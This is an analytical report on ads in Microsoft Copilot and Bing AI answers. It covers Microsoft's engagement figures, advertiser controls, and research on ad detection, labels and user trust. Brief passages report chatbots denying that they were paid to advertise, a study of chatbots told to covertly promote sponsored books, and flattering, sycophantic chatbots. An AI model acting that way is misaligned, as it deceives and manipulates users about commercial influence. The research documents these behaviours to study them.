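In July 2025 Nicole Schumacher of Microsoft said the company had seen twice the click-through rate "when Copilot is part of the user journey". That wording could include clicks on ordinary search ads by people who had also used Copilot. Five weeks later, Microsoft Advertising's *73% higher CTRs* (2025) gave a smaller figure but made a clearer comparison with ordinary search on Microsoft's own sites. Microsoft Advertising's *Reimagining Search campaigns for the AI era with AI Max* (2026) gave the 101% figure a year after that. "Engagement" there probably means the click-through rate. If so, Copilot's advantage grew during 2025.

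Suppose people click on 2% of an advertiser's ordinary search ads, and 5% of those clicks lead to a conversion. Ten thousand showings then produce 200 clicks and 10 conversions. If the click rate were 73% higher in Copilot and the conversion rate 16% higher, as in Microsoft's August 2025 figures, the same number of showings would produce 346 clicks and about 20 conversions.

But an advertiser that pays per click also pays for the extra clicks, so the 16% higher conversion rate matters more than the 73% higher click-through rate. If a click cost the same in both places, each conversion would be about 14% cheaper in Copilot. Microsoft did not publish Copilot's price per click with these figures.

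A higher click-through rate also does not mean more clicks in total. If a search page shows four ads and people click on each 2% of the time, 100 pages produce eight clicks. At the higher rate, 100 Copilot answers with one ad each would produce only about 3.5 clicks. Schumacher said that ordinary search remained the main place for advertisers who wanted volume.

Microsoft also measured "quick backs", in which someone clicks on an ad and returns to the search results within 20 seconds. They were 59% less common in Copilot for multimedia ads, 52% for standard text ads and 19% for shopping ads. Microsoft took this as a sign of greater satisfaction, which may be right. But a person who clicks on an ad in Copilot leaves a conversation rather than a results page, and Microsoft did not explain how it counted returns there. People also have more reason to return quickly to a results page, because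 it has several other ads and links to try.

Microsoft also said, according to MediaPost, that conversions from Copilot ads had increased "by 1.3x" since the November 2024 relaunch. This could mean 30% more or 130% more. If it refers to the number of conversions and not the rate, growth in the number of Copilot users could explain some or all of the increase.

### Purchases after using Copilot

Microsoft has used the 53% figure longer than any of the others. Schumacher cited it without explanation in July 2025, a footnote explained it that August, and Microsoft repeated it in August 2026, when the data were 20 months old.

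According to the footnote, the figure covers users of Microsoft's Edge browser worldwide over 11 days, including the last shopping days before Christmas. Microsoft Advertising looked at the 30 minutes before and after each use of Copilot and assumed purchases based on web addresses, presumably those of pages that shops display after an order. The footnote does not mention ads, so someone who asked Copilot about headphones, saw no ad and then bought a pair would apparently count.

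PPC Land's *AI-powered search transforms advertising landscape* describes the comparison as between people who used Copilot and people who had no help from AI, while PPC Land's *Microsoft Copilot achieves 73% higher click-through rates in advertising study* describes it as between Copilot and traditional search. Microsoft's footnote suggests that the company compared purchases after people used Copilot with purchases before.

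A problem with a before-and-after comparison is that people ask for advice before they buy, so purchases would cluster after the conversation even if Copilot's advice made no difference. Someone who asks at 8:00 which headphones to get might order them at 8:20, but would have had no reason to ask if they had already ordered at 7:50. This could also explain why the increase was 194% when the conversation was explicitly about shopping.

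Microsoft also analyzed only journeys that ended in a purchase. This excluded everyone who used Copilot and bought nothing, so the result cannot show that Copilot makes people more likely to buy.

Comparing people who used Copilot with people who did not would avoid the timing problem, but the two groups may have had different intentions from the start. Suppose there are two kinds of shopper. Ready buyers make a purchase 20% of the time and browsers 5% of the time, whether or not they use Copilot. Ready buyers account for half of the journeys that include Copilot but only a fifth of the others:

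| | Ready buyers | Browsers | Share ending in a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys with Copilot | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Journeys without Copilot | 20% | 80% | 8% |

The first rate is 56% higher than the second, slightly more than the gap Microsoft reported, even though neither Copilot nor its ads affected anyone in this example. A simple comparison could also hide a real benefit if Copilot mainly attracted people who were early in their research.

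The November 2026 figure is even less specific. Search Engine Roundtable quotes Microsoft as reporting "a 21% increase in purchases after a Copilot interaction", with no period or comparison group. This may not be a drop from the earlier 53%, because the two numbers may measure different things. By 2026, users in the United States could also pay for some products inside Copilot, according to Microsoft Advertising's *Win across all three eras of the web* (2026), so Microsoft may have counted purchases differently. Like the older figure, this one is about the effect of using Copilot, not of seeing an ad there.

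### How Microsoft could test the effect

Copilot and its ads could each cause a purchase, so they need separate experiments. To test the ads, Microsoft would randomly assign each user to one of two groups for the whole experiment. Its software would choose ads as usual for both groups but show them to only one. Microsoft would then count purchases from the advertiser in both groups, including those by people who never clicked. People who were already ready to buy would be about equally common in the two groups, so a clear difference in purchases would be an effect of the ads.

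The experiment would have to be large, but Microsoft could run it. If 2% of people buy without the ad and 2.2% buy with it, Microsoft would need roughly 80,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Microsoft could measure the effect of Copilot itself by offering it more prominently to a random half of Edge users, then comparing everyone in the two halves. Comparing only the people who accepted the offer would bring back the original problem, because people already planning to buy might be more likely to accept.

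Microsoft already publishes experiments on other advertising products. The August 2026 post that repeats the 53% figure also introduces AI Max, a set of AI features for search campaigns, and cites 44 experiments in which advertisers ran campaigns with and without the features. Microsoft Advertising says that advertisers saw "at least an 8% increase" in conversions. Microsoft discloses in a footnote that only ten of the 44 experiments had statistically significant positive results, which lets readers see that "at least" is too strong for a typical advertiser.

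Microsoft Advertising cited a randomised experiment when it reported in April 2026 that AI-optimised ad text had raised click-through rates by 5%, but it has not described such an experiment for the Copilot figures.

### What advertisers can control and see

A company that advertises on Bing may be advertising in Copilot without having decided to. *How to Advertise in Microsoft Copilot* (Samycia, 2026), a guide written for a marketing agency, reports that, according to Microsoft's documentation, eligible campaigns enter Copilot automatically and advertisers cannot opt out separately. Advertisers had complained about the same thing in 2023. The guide advises companies to remove from their eligible campaigns any text or image they don't want in Copilot. That would also remove it from ordinary search.

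Schumacher said the best way to get ads into Copilot was to use Performance Max campaigns, because they give Microsoft's software the most freedom to match products to what users want. Advertisers who use them also give up the most control over placement, because the software chooses where their ads appear.

Since August 2026 advertisers have also been able to use AI Max, which gives the software more freedom within an ordinary search campaign. It does three things. For a shop that bids on "men's wetsuit", for example, it could:

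- show the shop's ad to someone who asks how to stay warm while diving in October;
- write a new headline to suit that question;
- send the person to a page of thick wetsuits instead of the shop's home page.

Microsoft turns AI Max on by default in new search campaigns, but advertisers can switch it off. They can also exclude particular brands, or words such as "cure" that might cause legal trouble. Companies that insist on fixed wording may appear less often, and a columnist who works for Microsoft warns in Search Engine Journal's *How To Leverage AI Ad Placements For Stronger PPC Performance* that they may not be able to use AI placements as fully as others. The columnist also admits that these placements "still have an air of mystery about them".

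Since 1 October 2026, advertisers have not been able to set a maximum price per click in several kinds of new campaign with automated bidding, according to Microsoft Advertising's *AI Max for Search and other product news for August 2026* (2026). Microsoft argued that these caps conflicted with advertisers' other targets and made results worse.

In September 2023, no advertiser could see its Copilot results separately. Three years later, Samycia wrote that the availability of such reports may differ by campaign type, account and market, and warned advertisers not to assume that all their Microsoft results came from Copilot. Advertisers do not receive transcripts of Copilot conversations.

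Microsoft presents the reports that come with AI Max as evidence of transparency. They show which searches the software matched to an ad, what text it wrote and which page it sent people to. Microsoft does not say that they show whether the ad ran in Copilot or in ordinary search.

Without separate figures for Copilot, advertisers can learn very little about it from their overall results. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 clicks a month, 30 of them from Copilot, and 5% of clicks from ordinary search lead to a sale. Even if Copilot's clicks led to sales twice as often, the shop would make 51 or 52 sales instead of 50. Its sales would normally vary by more than that from month to month.

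Companies can get more detail about their unpaid appearances in AI answers. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft Advertising Adds AI Visibility Insights, PMax Testing, And Creative Preview Updates* describes reports in Microsoft's Clarity tool that show how often AI answers cite a company's website compared with its competitors'. The reports also show which searches the AI ran before answering, and Microsoft suggests using those searches to find new keywords to bid on.

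The same article describes two kinds of experiment that advertisers can run on Performance Max. An uplift experiment measures the effect of adding Performance Max to existing campaigns, while an upgrade experiment compares an existing campaign with a Performance Max replacement. Microsoft recommends having at least 30 conversions in the previous 30 days and waiting 4 to 12 weeks for a result.

Advertisers can use these experiments to test whether Performance Max is worth the money, and Microsoft reports an average gain of 8% in conversions. Performance Max also places ads elsewhere on Microsoft's network, so the experiments can't show whether Copilot contributed to the gain. Microsoft doesn't let advertisers turn off only their Copilot ads, which they would need to do to test Copilot separately.

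Independent accounts from advertisers are scarce. The retailer BBQGuys said AI Max had brought in extra sales with a higher average value, and Best Buy praised the Offer Highlights feature. Both statements appear in Microsoft's posts, and neither gives a result for Copilot. In *What’s New with Microsoft Ads + Copilot* (2026), ResponseMine, another marketing agency, says the ads are worth testing because clicks cost less than on Google and few companies were competing for AI placements. Neither reason shows that the ads work. No advertiser appears to have published results for Copilot ads alone.

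### Ads in Copilot and Bing in late 2026

In November 2026, Search Engine Roundtable received a screenshot of ads in a Copilot answer. Its reporter, who had not covered these ads before, suspected they were not new. The reporter tried about a dozen queries, saw no ads and asked readers whether they had seen any. Navah Hopkins of Microsoft then confirmed that ads had been running in Copilot "since 2024". The chatbot had carried ads since February 2023, so Hopkins was probably counting from the October 2024 redesign.

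Even someone who follows search advertising for a living can miss the ads in Copilot, so ordinary users can easily conclude that it has none. Copilot shows few ads, and only when it detects a commercial purpose. If one shopping question in ten produced an ad, a person who asked 12 would have a 28% chance of seeing none. People with a Microsoft 365 subscription may never see one.

The product names also cause confusion, because people can mistake a statement about another Microsoft product called Copilot for one about the chatbot. In 2026 Microsoft dropped the Copilot name from parts of Bing where people had seen ads. The Copilot Search box became AI Overviews (AI-written summaries in the search results), and the fuller Copilot Search page became AI Mode.

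Ads reached the AI Overviews that autumn. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing Showing Ads Within Copilot AI Overviews* included a user's screenshot of them at the end of October, though its reporter could not make the ads appear. About three weeks later, Microsoft confirmed they were available in all markets except China. Advertisers did not need a separate campaign for these ads either. In Microsoft's example, someone asks Bing about a trip to Snowdonia National Park, and a hotel's ad appears next to a suggested itinerary.

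Microsoft described these ads as "next to" the answer, while Search Engine Roundtable described them as within it. The difference matters in the Snowdonia example because readers could mistake a hotel ad between two days of an itinerary for part of the recommended trip.

In AI Mode, Bing put ads at the top of the results, whereas Copilot puts them below its answer. The ads also appeared when users asked follow-up questions. The "sponsored" labels were so muted that Search Engine Roundtable's reporter did not notice at first that the items were ads. Bing then removed the outline around some of the ads, which made them blend further into the organic response, according to the site's *Bing AI Mode Ads Getting Harder To See*.

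An outline is the kind of visual cue that FTC staff recommended in 2013, so removing it makes users rely more on the label, which was already faint. The evidence is a few screenshots and one reporter's impression, and Microsoft often tests several designs at once, so it is unclear how many people saw this version. The site had also reported almost transparent ad labels elsewhere on Bing earlier in the year.

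## What studies and surveys say about users' reactions

Microsoft's figures show that people click on ads in Copilot, but they don't measure whether people know they are clicking on ads or trust the answers above them less. Outside researchers have studied both questions since 2023. Most tested ads written into the sentences of an answer, a format that neither Microsoft nor Perplexity said it sold, so their results apply only partly to Copilot's ad block and Perplexity's sponsored questions.

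### Noticing ads written into an answer

The research began within months of the first ads in Bing Chat, with a 2023 pilot by Zelch and colleagues. They tried GPT-4, You Chat and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. GPT-3.5 simply added a promotional sentence at the end instead of blending the ad into its answer. The annotators knew they were looking for ads, so the next step was to test people who did not know this.

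Zelch, Hagen and Potthast (2024), in *A User Study on the Acceptance of Native Advertising in Generative IR*, recruited 175 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The participants read answers to everyday questions, such as what to watch or how to bake a chocolate cake. GPT-4 or You Chat had worked brands into the answers without labeling them as ads. At least five people rated each of the 100 texts from 1 to 6 for how informative and coherent it was, and they could add comments. The researchers then revealed that the texts contained ads and asked participants to rate them again.

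Before the researchers revealed the ads, 60 of the 175 participants (34%) mentioned them. One wrote that a closing line about Samsung "feels like it is an advertisement". The 34% is a minimum for the share who noticed the ads, because nobody had asked about them and some participants may have noticed a brand without commenting on it.

Participants' ratings hardly changed after they learned about the ads, and no average in the main results fell by more than 0.2 points. This is weak evidence that people did not mind the ads, because participants may have wanted to be consistent with the ratings they had just given. The researchers also did not ask about trust, and a reader can find an answer informative but still suspect the motives behind it.

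Participants objected more when an answer contained many brands. One answer about organising a dinner party recommended Hallmark invitations, Blue Apron meals, Philips Hue lighting and several other products. A participant who had not yet heard about the ads called it "obviously paid sponsorship", and readers gave the brands an average relevance score of 1.9 out of 6. But people disagreed about the same product. One thought the mention of Maggi seasoning did not seem forced because the recipe required it, while another thought the recipe did not require it and the mention was "an obvious advert".

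### Software that looks for ads

An ad blocker might find ads of this kind that readers miss. For *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024), Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues collected 11,303 real answers from Copilot and YouChat on commercial subjects such as banking and holidays. They used GPT-4 to produce 6,041 versions with an ad inserted, and trained two small language models to tell the difference.

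The better of the two detectors found 97% of the ads in a test covering all the subjects, and 98% of what it flagged was an ad. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, found 77%, and more than half of what it flagged was not an inserted ad.

The most useful results for understanding users come from three people who checked a sample of GPT-4's mistakes:

- Of 50 ads that GPT-4 had missed, the annotators missed only three. People who are looking for ads can apparently find most of them, which suggests that the participants in the user study missed ads mainly because they were not looking.
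- Of 50 passages that GPT-4 had wrongly flagged, most of the annotators also considered 26 to be advertising. Copilot and YouChat had sometimes picked up promotional language from company websites.

The second result means that readers can't identify an ad by its tone, because an unpaid answer may sound like advertising and a well-written ad may sound neutral. Readers need a label to distinguish them.

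In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a larger collection that included answers from Perplexity. They varied whether the ads were open or covert and whether they listed facts or appealed to emotions, as advertisers might do to avoid an ad blocker. The best detectors still worked well, but the simple ones that could run easily on a user's device were much less reliable.

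In both projects, researchers added ads to real answers, so the results do not show that Copilot or Perplexity hid ads in their answers. Heineking and colleagues knew of no public collection of real ads written by language models. An ad blocker would not need this technology to find a labelled block below an answer.

### A label that half the participants missed

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, added a label. They built a working chatbot and tested it on 179 people in the United States, who believed that the study was about the chatbot's personality. The participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as writing a story, planning meals and drafting a cover letter. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

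- a chatbot without ads;
- a chatbot that wove ads for relevant products into its answers, without a label;
- the same chatbot with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer that contained an ad.

Some participants in each group used GPT-4o and the others used GPT-3.5. Clicking the "Sponsored" link opened a panel that listed the advertised products and explained why the user was seeing them. The researchers based the design partly on Bing Chat's early ads.

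The chatbot advertised products almost eight times per conversation on average. Depending on the version and model, 67% to 88% of the people who saw ads noticed products or brands, but fewer realised these were advertisements. One participant recalled seeing the education companies Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy.

Of the participants shown the label, 29 (49%) said they had not noticed it. Only three or four clicked on it; the paper gives both numbers, but three fits the percentage. About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising instead. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise, much as Bing Chat had once denied showing ads.

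Even the 51% may be too high, because people sometimes remember labels that were never there. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on a different subject in which 150 of the 509 people who had seen no label on a chatbot later said they had seen one.

Tang and colleagues' result applies best to the similarly small "Ad" mark in Bing Chat in 2023. Some of their participants mistook the advertisers' links for sources, a mistake that was also easy to make with the Honda answer. Malwarebytes had likewise thought that users could easily miss the label on the fake Advanced IP Scanner ad. The result applies much less to Copilot since October 2024, because a separate block with its own heading is harder to overlook than a small link in a corner.

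### A label that changed few choices

A label can also be ineffective even when people see it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 frequent readers of e-books. Each participant chose a Kindle book to receive after the study, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

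| What participants used | Label | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | None | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | None | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | None | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning at the start | "Sponsored" beside each promoted book | 55.5% | 35.1% |
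| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | None | 40.7% | 9.5% |

What the chatbot wrote about the books affected people's choices far more than the books' position did. Replacing the search page with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first did not significantly change the share of people who chose one, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to promote them.

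The label and warning together reduced that share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Going by the published margins of error, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one. Even a 12-point reduction would have left sponsored books far more popular than they were with the neutral chatbot.

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero, so the 35.1% is not the share of people who saw the label. Some participants may have read the word "Sponsored" but not thought of open advertising as bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

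The researchers did not test a neutral chatbot with labelled books, which would be the closest equivalent to Copilot's ad block. They tested the neutral chatbot only without labels, and the labels only with a chatbot set up to sell.

Copilot's ad voice falls between the neutral descriptions and the sales talk, depending on its wording. The gap between 26.8% and 61.2% suggests that this wording could affect users' choices more than the label on the block does.

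### Labels and trust

*GenAI Advertising* states in its abstract that people found the chatbot less trustworthy once they knew about the ads, but its detailed results are more mixed. People who used GPT-4o with labelled ads rated it lower on every scale than those who saw the same ads without labels. But both groups rated it more helpful and credible than the group that saw no ads.

Tang and colleagues suggest that product names and links may have looked like references and made the answers seem better supported. But each group had only about 30 people, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

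Opinions became much more negative when the researchers raised advertising. Participants then called the ads manipulative and intrusive, and 22 reported that ads and product placement had reduced their trust in the chatbot. One objected to an ad for the design service Canva that the chatbot had written into a cover letter, which made the applicant appear to be promoting Canva. An ad in a block below the answer could not have caused that problem, since the user would not copy it into the letter.

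Two larger experiments tested warnings on chatbots that weren't selling anything. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that people were harder to persuade when they were told that a chatbot was meant to persuade them. About 79% of those who were told this remembered it.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them and take their side. Some first saw a warning about this. The warnings lowered trust slightly but had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice. The largest reduction in trust was 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw that warning would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who saw no warning about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

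The results on persuasion are less contradictory than they look, because Salvi and colleagues' label also moved choices in the expected direction, and their experiment could not rule out a moderate effect. Warnings probably help somewhat, but they do not reliably cancel out a chatbot's influence.

### What people say in surveys

The most widely quoted survey result is that 63% of US adults would trust AI search results less if they contained ads. Ipsos (2026) questioned 1,085 adults online on 27 and 28 January 2026, shortly before OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT. It asked how far they agreed with the statement "Having ads in AI search results will make me trust the results less":

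| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 27% |
| Somewhat agree | 36% |
| Somewhat disagree | 17% |
| Strongly disagree | 7% |
| Don't know | 12% |

Ipsos recruited people from online panels and similar sources rather than by random sampling, then weighted the answers to match US adults. It estimates the uncertainty at about 5 percentage points either way, so a majority probably agreed.

People tend to agree with survey statements, which may have raised the figure. But respondents did not agree with everything. Only 36% agreed with the more favourable statement that ads would simplify their buying experience, and 52% disagreed.

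A bigger limitation is that Ipsos asked respondents to make a prediction about ads without describing them. One person may have imagined a labelled box under an answer, and another a paid sentence hidden inside it. Many had little experience to draw on. Among respondents with at least some familiarity with AI, 54% had used an AI search program in the previous month. Ipsos connected the result to OpenAI's plans in its article about the survey, *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more*. The question was not specifically about Copilot or Perplexity.

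Microsoft had published a much more favourable survey two years earlier. In Microsoft Advertising's *Consumer trust and ad potential in conversational search* (2024), conducted with the advertising group Publicis Media, 33% of respondents said they had noticed ads in chat results. Of these, 46% said the ads had improved their results and 30% said they had made no difference. The survey also found that 27% thought ads raised their trust in the chat results and 16% thought they lowered it.

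Microsoft concluded from its survey that ads do not have a negative impact on trust, although some respondents said ads lowered theirs. It did not publish the number of respondents, their country or the wording of the questions, and it did not make clear whether the trust figures cover everyone or only those who had noticed ads. The survey also found that ChatGPT, which carried no ads in 2024, had more users than other AI platforms. Some of the 33% who recalled seeing ads may therefore have seen them elsewhere.

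Smaller and less detailed surveys also give very different impressions:

- *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) includes a survey of 48 people from April 2025. About 65% considered ads in AI answers unacceptable and 4%, or two people, considered them acceptable. Most expected such ads within a year, although Bing Chat had introduced ads more than two years earlier.
- A commentary in Fortune (2026) cites a survey by the research company Outward Intelligence, in which 41% of US adults called AI ads intrusive and 33% said it depended on how closely the ads were personalised. The commentary concludes that most people care about how companies deliver ads, not whether ads exist. But someone who calls ads intrusive may well want none at all.
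- In Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*, 43% said they would probably click through to an advertiser's website after seeing a relevant ad in an AI assistant. A third worried that answers would become biased towards advertisers, and 28% that ads would become hard to distinguish from real answers.

The disagreement comes partly from how the questions were worded. Zappi asked about a "relevant" ad, which people will find more useful than an irrelevant one, while Ipsos asked directly about losing trust.

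### Why people's answers and behaviour differ

Most people in the Ipsos survey expected to trust results with ads less, yet participants in the experiments often rated answers with ads highly and chose sponsored products. These findings can be consistent because people cannot react to an ad they have not recognised, whereas survey respondents know they are being asked about ads. Tang and colleagues saw this change within a single session. Participants who had just given the chatbot good ratings began to criticise its ads as soon as they were asked about advertising.

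The Ipsos question also does not measure how much trust people would lose. Someone who would trust an answer slightly less but keep using the product as before counts towards the 63%, as does someone who would stop using it.

The 43% in Zappi's survey is also hard to compare with real click-through rates, because it is a share of people, while a click-through rate is a share of ad showings. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that some early advertisers in ChatGPT had click-through rates of around 0.91%, against an average of 6.4% for Google Search. Someone with a 0.91% chance of clicking on each ad would have a 43% chance of clicking at least once after seeing 62 ads. A low click-through rate does not prove distrust, since a person who already has a good answer may have no reason to click.

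Salvi and colleagues tested whether people changed their choices after learning about the promotion. Participants could keep their chosen book or exchange it for $1, and in each group between 30% and 39% kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups whose chatbot had promoted books, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. If 35% of a group had first kept the book, a 5-point fall would mean that about one in seven of them changed their minds.

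The fall was just as large among participants who had seen the "Sponsored" labels. They should have had less to discover, so perhaps they had not fully registered the labels. The researchers' explanation of the experiment may also have made people uncomfortable, regardless of what they already knew.

None of these studies tested Perplexity's main argument for giving up ads, that ads would lead users to doubt all its answers. To test this, researchers would have to follow people for weeks and measure their trust in answers both with and without ads.

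### The formats that companies actually sold

Qiu and Mei pointed out in May 2026 that the major companies keep ads visibly separate from AI answers, while the research showing that users miss ads is about ads woven into the text. Comparing the two companies' main formats with the experiments shows how little the research covers:

| Format | Closest user test found | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
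| "Ad" mark in place of a citation (Bing Chat) | Tang and colleagues' "Sponsored" link | Their label applied to a whole answer with ads in its text |
| Ad in a hover box (Bing Chat) | None | |
| Labelled ads below the answer (Bing Chat and Copilot) | Salvi and colleagues' sponsored books | No group had both labels and a neutral chatbot |
| Ad voice (Copilot) | Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbot | It had instructions to sell, not just to introduce an ad |
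| Sponsored follow-up question (Perplexity) | None | |

Outside researchers do not appear to have tested users' reactions to any of these formats with real ads in Microsoft's or Perplexity's live products. The companies may have run their own tests, but they have not published any that measured whether users recognised the ads or trusted the answers less.

The sponsored question is the hardest format to judge from existing research. Its label was next to the question, so users may have noticed it more easily than a small link at the end of an answer. But none of these studies shows whether sponsored questions change what people choose.

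Researchers could test this by adapting the book experiment. They would give everyone the same first answer, then show a random half a labelled sponsored question about one brand and the other half an ordinary follow-up question. They would compare the products each half chose, including the choices of people who never clicked, to see whether the sponsored question had influenced them. Afterwards, they would ask participants who had paid for the question, to see whether they had understood the label.
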